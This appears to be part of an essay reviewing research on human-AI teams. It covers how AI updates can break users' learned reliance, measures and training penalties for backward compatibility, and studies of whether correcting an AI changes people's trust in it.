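An update can raise an agent's average score and still make the agent worse to work with. Users learn from experience when to override an agent, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, studied whether updates are compatible with what users have learned. A shorter version of their paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will return to hospital. The doctor has learned to trust it for elderly patients. A new version raises accuracy from 95% to 98%, but its mistakes are on elderly patients, whose predictions the doctor no longer checks.

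Bansal and colleagues tested this with online workers in a game about sorting boxes. An AI assistant called Marvin predicts whether each box is defective. A worker who accepts its answer earns 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 cents if it is wrong. The worker can instead have the correct answer computed and earn nothing for that box. Marvin starts out right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer earns 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents on average. To make money, workers have to learn which boxes Marvin gets wrong.

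Suppose 20 of every 100 boxes are blue squares, and Marvin gets all of them wrong. An experienced worker computes the answers for those and accepts Marvin's answers for the other 80. An update then raises Marvin's accuracy to 85%, and the worker keeps computing the answers for blue squares and accepting the rest.

| Marvin | Boxes it gets wrong | Accepted answers that are right | Accepted answers that are wrong | Earnings per 100 boxes |
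|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update (80%) | 20 blue squares | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| Compatible update (85%) | 15 of the blue squares | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| Incompatible update (85%) | 15 red circles | 65 | 15 | $0.20 |

The incompatible update makes Marvin more accurate but eliminates nearly all of the experienced worker's earnings. A newcomer who accepted every recommendation would earn $1.00 with it, five times as much as the experienced worker. Each new error costs the experienced worker 20 cents (the 4 they would have earned plus the 16 they lose), while each corrected error is worth at most 4 cents once they notice the correction. It therefore takes at least five corrected errors to make up for one new error.

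In the experiment, workers sorted 75 boxes before the update and 75 after it. Those who got an incompatible update did worse than workers whose Marvin stayed at 80% accuracy, and those who got a compatible one did better. The researchers chose the payoffs to imitate high-stakes work. With a milder penalty for errors, the incompatible update would hurt workers' results less.

The loss is also temporary if people learn where the new errors are. In the example, a worker who has fully relearned Marvin's weaknesses earns $3.40 per 100 boxes, which is 0.2 cents a box more than before the update. But until then, they can lose 3 cents a box. If they lost that much on each of ten boxes while relearning, they would need another 150 boxes to make up the loss, twice as many as the experiment allowed. An agent that keeps learning from corrections might change again before its user breaks even.

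This complicates the grid study's results, because the study counted the agent with the higher average as the correct choice. Someone who kept an old agent because they knew where it went wrong would have been marked wrong, even if they could have used it more safely than the new one.

### Making updates that people can live with

Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of cases the old system got right that the new one also gets right. In the box example, the compatible update scores 100% and the incompatible one 65/80, or 81%. They also trained programs to predict reoffending, hospital deaths and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The extra data improved the predictions, but compatibility was only 40% to 76%. Few real updates involve 25 times as much data, so compatibility may usually be higher than this.

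Their remedy adds a penalty during training for getting those cases wrong:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old system got right

If λ is 1, a new error counts twice as much as an old error that the program fails to correct. At first, raising λ improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but reaching high compatibility noticeably reduced accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user's experience of the system, which improved the trade-off for some users much more than for others.

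Unlike a classifier, a robot or driving agent usually has no list of right answers that an update should preserve. Its trainers could instead treat its actions as right wherever they didn't intervene, and penalise updates that change those actions. This would suit human-in-the-loop training, although an inattentive supervisor also leaves mistakes uncorrected.

The program could also help people notice that their habits are out of date. Xiao and colleagues describe a system by Okamura and Yamada that tracked how people relied on it and alerted those who seemed to trust it too much or too little. After an update, such an alert might shorten the time people need to relearn when to rely on the program.

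### What people said and what they did

At the end of the grid study, participants chose whether they or the agent would play one more game, with a bonus that depended on the score. They also rated the agent's skill from 1 (much worse than their own) to 7 (much better). The table compares the largest-difference group, whose average rating was 3.64, with each of the other groups.

| Compared with | Agent's skill rating | Difference in how many let the agent play |
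|---|---|---|
| Same board | 3.13 (p = 0.026) | p = 0.068 |
| No demonstration | 3.09 (p = 0.014) | p = 0.078 |
| Random board | No significant difference reported | p = 0.02 |

The largest-difference group did best on both measures, but the groups it clearly beat differ between the two. The tests were one-sided, meaning they covered only a difference in the predicted direction. This halves the p-values, so most of these results are borderline. The questions also differ slightly, because someone might let a slightly worse agent play to save effort.

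Letting the agent play more often isn't necessarily better. The largest-difference group had also ended up with better agents, which averaged 9.77 points, compared with 9.02 in the random-board group and 8.11 in the group without a demonstration. That last group couldn't refuse bad updates, which probably lowered its score. Within the largest-difference group, people who let the agent play had better agents than people who didn't, which is better evidence of appropriate reliance. The other groups showed no such pattern. Judging whether each decision was right would require comparing the agent with that participant's own play.

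*Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a closer comparison of the two measures, in which people report their trust after each decision and then accept or reject the AI system's next recommendation. The hypothesis is that high trust leads people to accept wrong advice and low trust leads them to reject right advice. In earlier research cited in the paper, people's general tendency to trust did not predict their reliance.

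### Trust among people who give corrections

Everyone in the grid study gave corrections, so it can't show whether giving them changes trust. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) tested this with 153 people, who checked pictures in which a program had supposedly drawn boxes around faces. Some only said whether each picture was marked correctly. Others also fixed the boxes, and believed that the program learned from their corrections. The researchers had drawn all the boxes in advance.

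People who fixed the boxes trusted the program less than the other group did and thought it less accurate, whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. They had spent more time on its mistakes, which may have made those mistakes easier to remember. But both groups noticed when accuracy rose from 70% to 90% or fell from 90% to 70%. People can evidently see an improvement when they check 30 pictures a round and every mistake is obvious. Those who saw accuracy rise were more likely than those who saw no change to say that the program had used their corrections properly, although it had used none of them.

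A follow-up by the same researchers gives weaker evidence that corrections reduce trust. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separately tested the effects of fixing boxes and of believing that the program was learning. Neither significantly affected stated trust among 107 people, although the abstract says that feedback lowered it. People who fixed boxes reported a steeper decline in accuracy, although it had stayed at 80%. The experiment reused some of the 2020 data, so it isn't an independent check on the earlier result.

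Honeycutt and colleagues then tried a more subjective task. A program sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that had most influenced each choice. Some people only reviewed the results, some corrected the program's choice of subject, and some also edited the list of words. In experiments with 144 online workers and 94 students, neither kind of feedback significantly affected people's trust in the program or their estimates of its accuracy. All the groups thought the program was improving, although its accuracy was again fixed at 80%.

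The researchers suggest that correcting an obvious mistake draws attention to the program's faults, while editing a list of words feels more like teaching it one's own way of thinking. This is plausible, but the tasks differed in other ways too. For example, the text program gave reasons for its answers, and people may have found those reasons more convincing as they got used to them. People who gave no feedback also believed the program had improved, so that belief can't have come from teaching it.

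### An accurate picture or unwarranted confidence

Teaching an agent may show people its limits. They have to notice a mistake to correct it, so they should learn more about the agent's weaknesses than someone who only sees its successes. This assumes that people can tell when a correction is necessary. Methods that learn from corrections usually make the same assumption, according to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), which studies how a robot's competence and the clarity of its movements affect the corrections people give.

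The opposite view is that people come to trust an agent because they helped to make it. Chi and Malle (2024) tested whether teaching a robot affects trust in it and report the result in their title, *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*. That finding could support either view, because trust in an imperfect learner is justified if people trust it only with what it has learned, but unwarranted if they trust it with everything. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) lists higher trust as a benefit of showing teachers what a robot has learned, but higher trust is a benefit only if it is warranted.

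There is little evidence that teaching an agent is enough for people to judge its quality accurately. All four groups in the grid study corrected their agents for five rounds, but people's decisions to rely on the agent clearly tracked its quality only in the largest-difference group. The demonstrations seem to have mattered more than the teaching. In the 2020 face experiment, correcting mistakes made people underestimate the program.

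The evidence for unwarranted confidence is somewhat better, but it mostly concerns single updates. People in the same-board group accepted 40 of the 69 updates that didn't improve the agent overall. They weren't overconfident about the agent in general, since the average participant in every group rated the agent below themselves. There is also evidence from systems that people can adjust. Honeycutt and colleagues cite a study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it even slightly. They also cite a study by Parra and Brusilovsky in which people who could adjust a recommendation system found the same recommendations more relevant and tended to accept one straight after making an adjustment. These studies suggest that a sense of control increases reliance, but adjusting a setting takes far less effort than teaching an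 agent and reveals less about its mistakes.

Comparing three people who use the same finished agent would separate the two views more clearly. One would train the agent, another would watch a recording of that training, and the third would see only the finished agent. Each would then answer every question alone before seeing the agent's advice, which would sometimes be wrong. If teaching gives an accurate picture of the agent, the trainer should accept more of the right advice and reject more of the wrong advice than the other two, but if it gives unwarranted confidence, the trainer should accept more of both. The researchers could then update the agent so that it made mistakes on different kinds of questions, and count how many wrong answers each person accepted before noticing the change.
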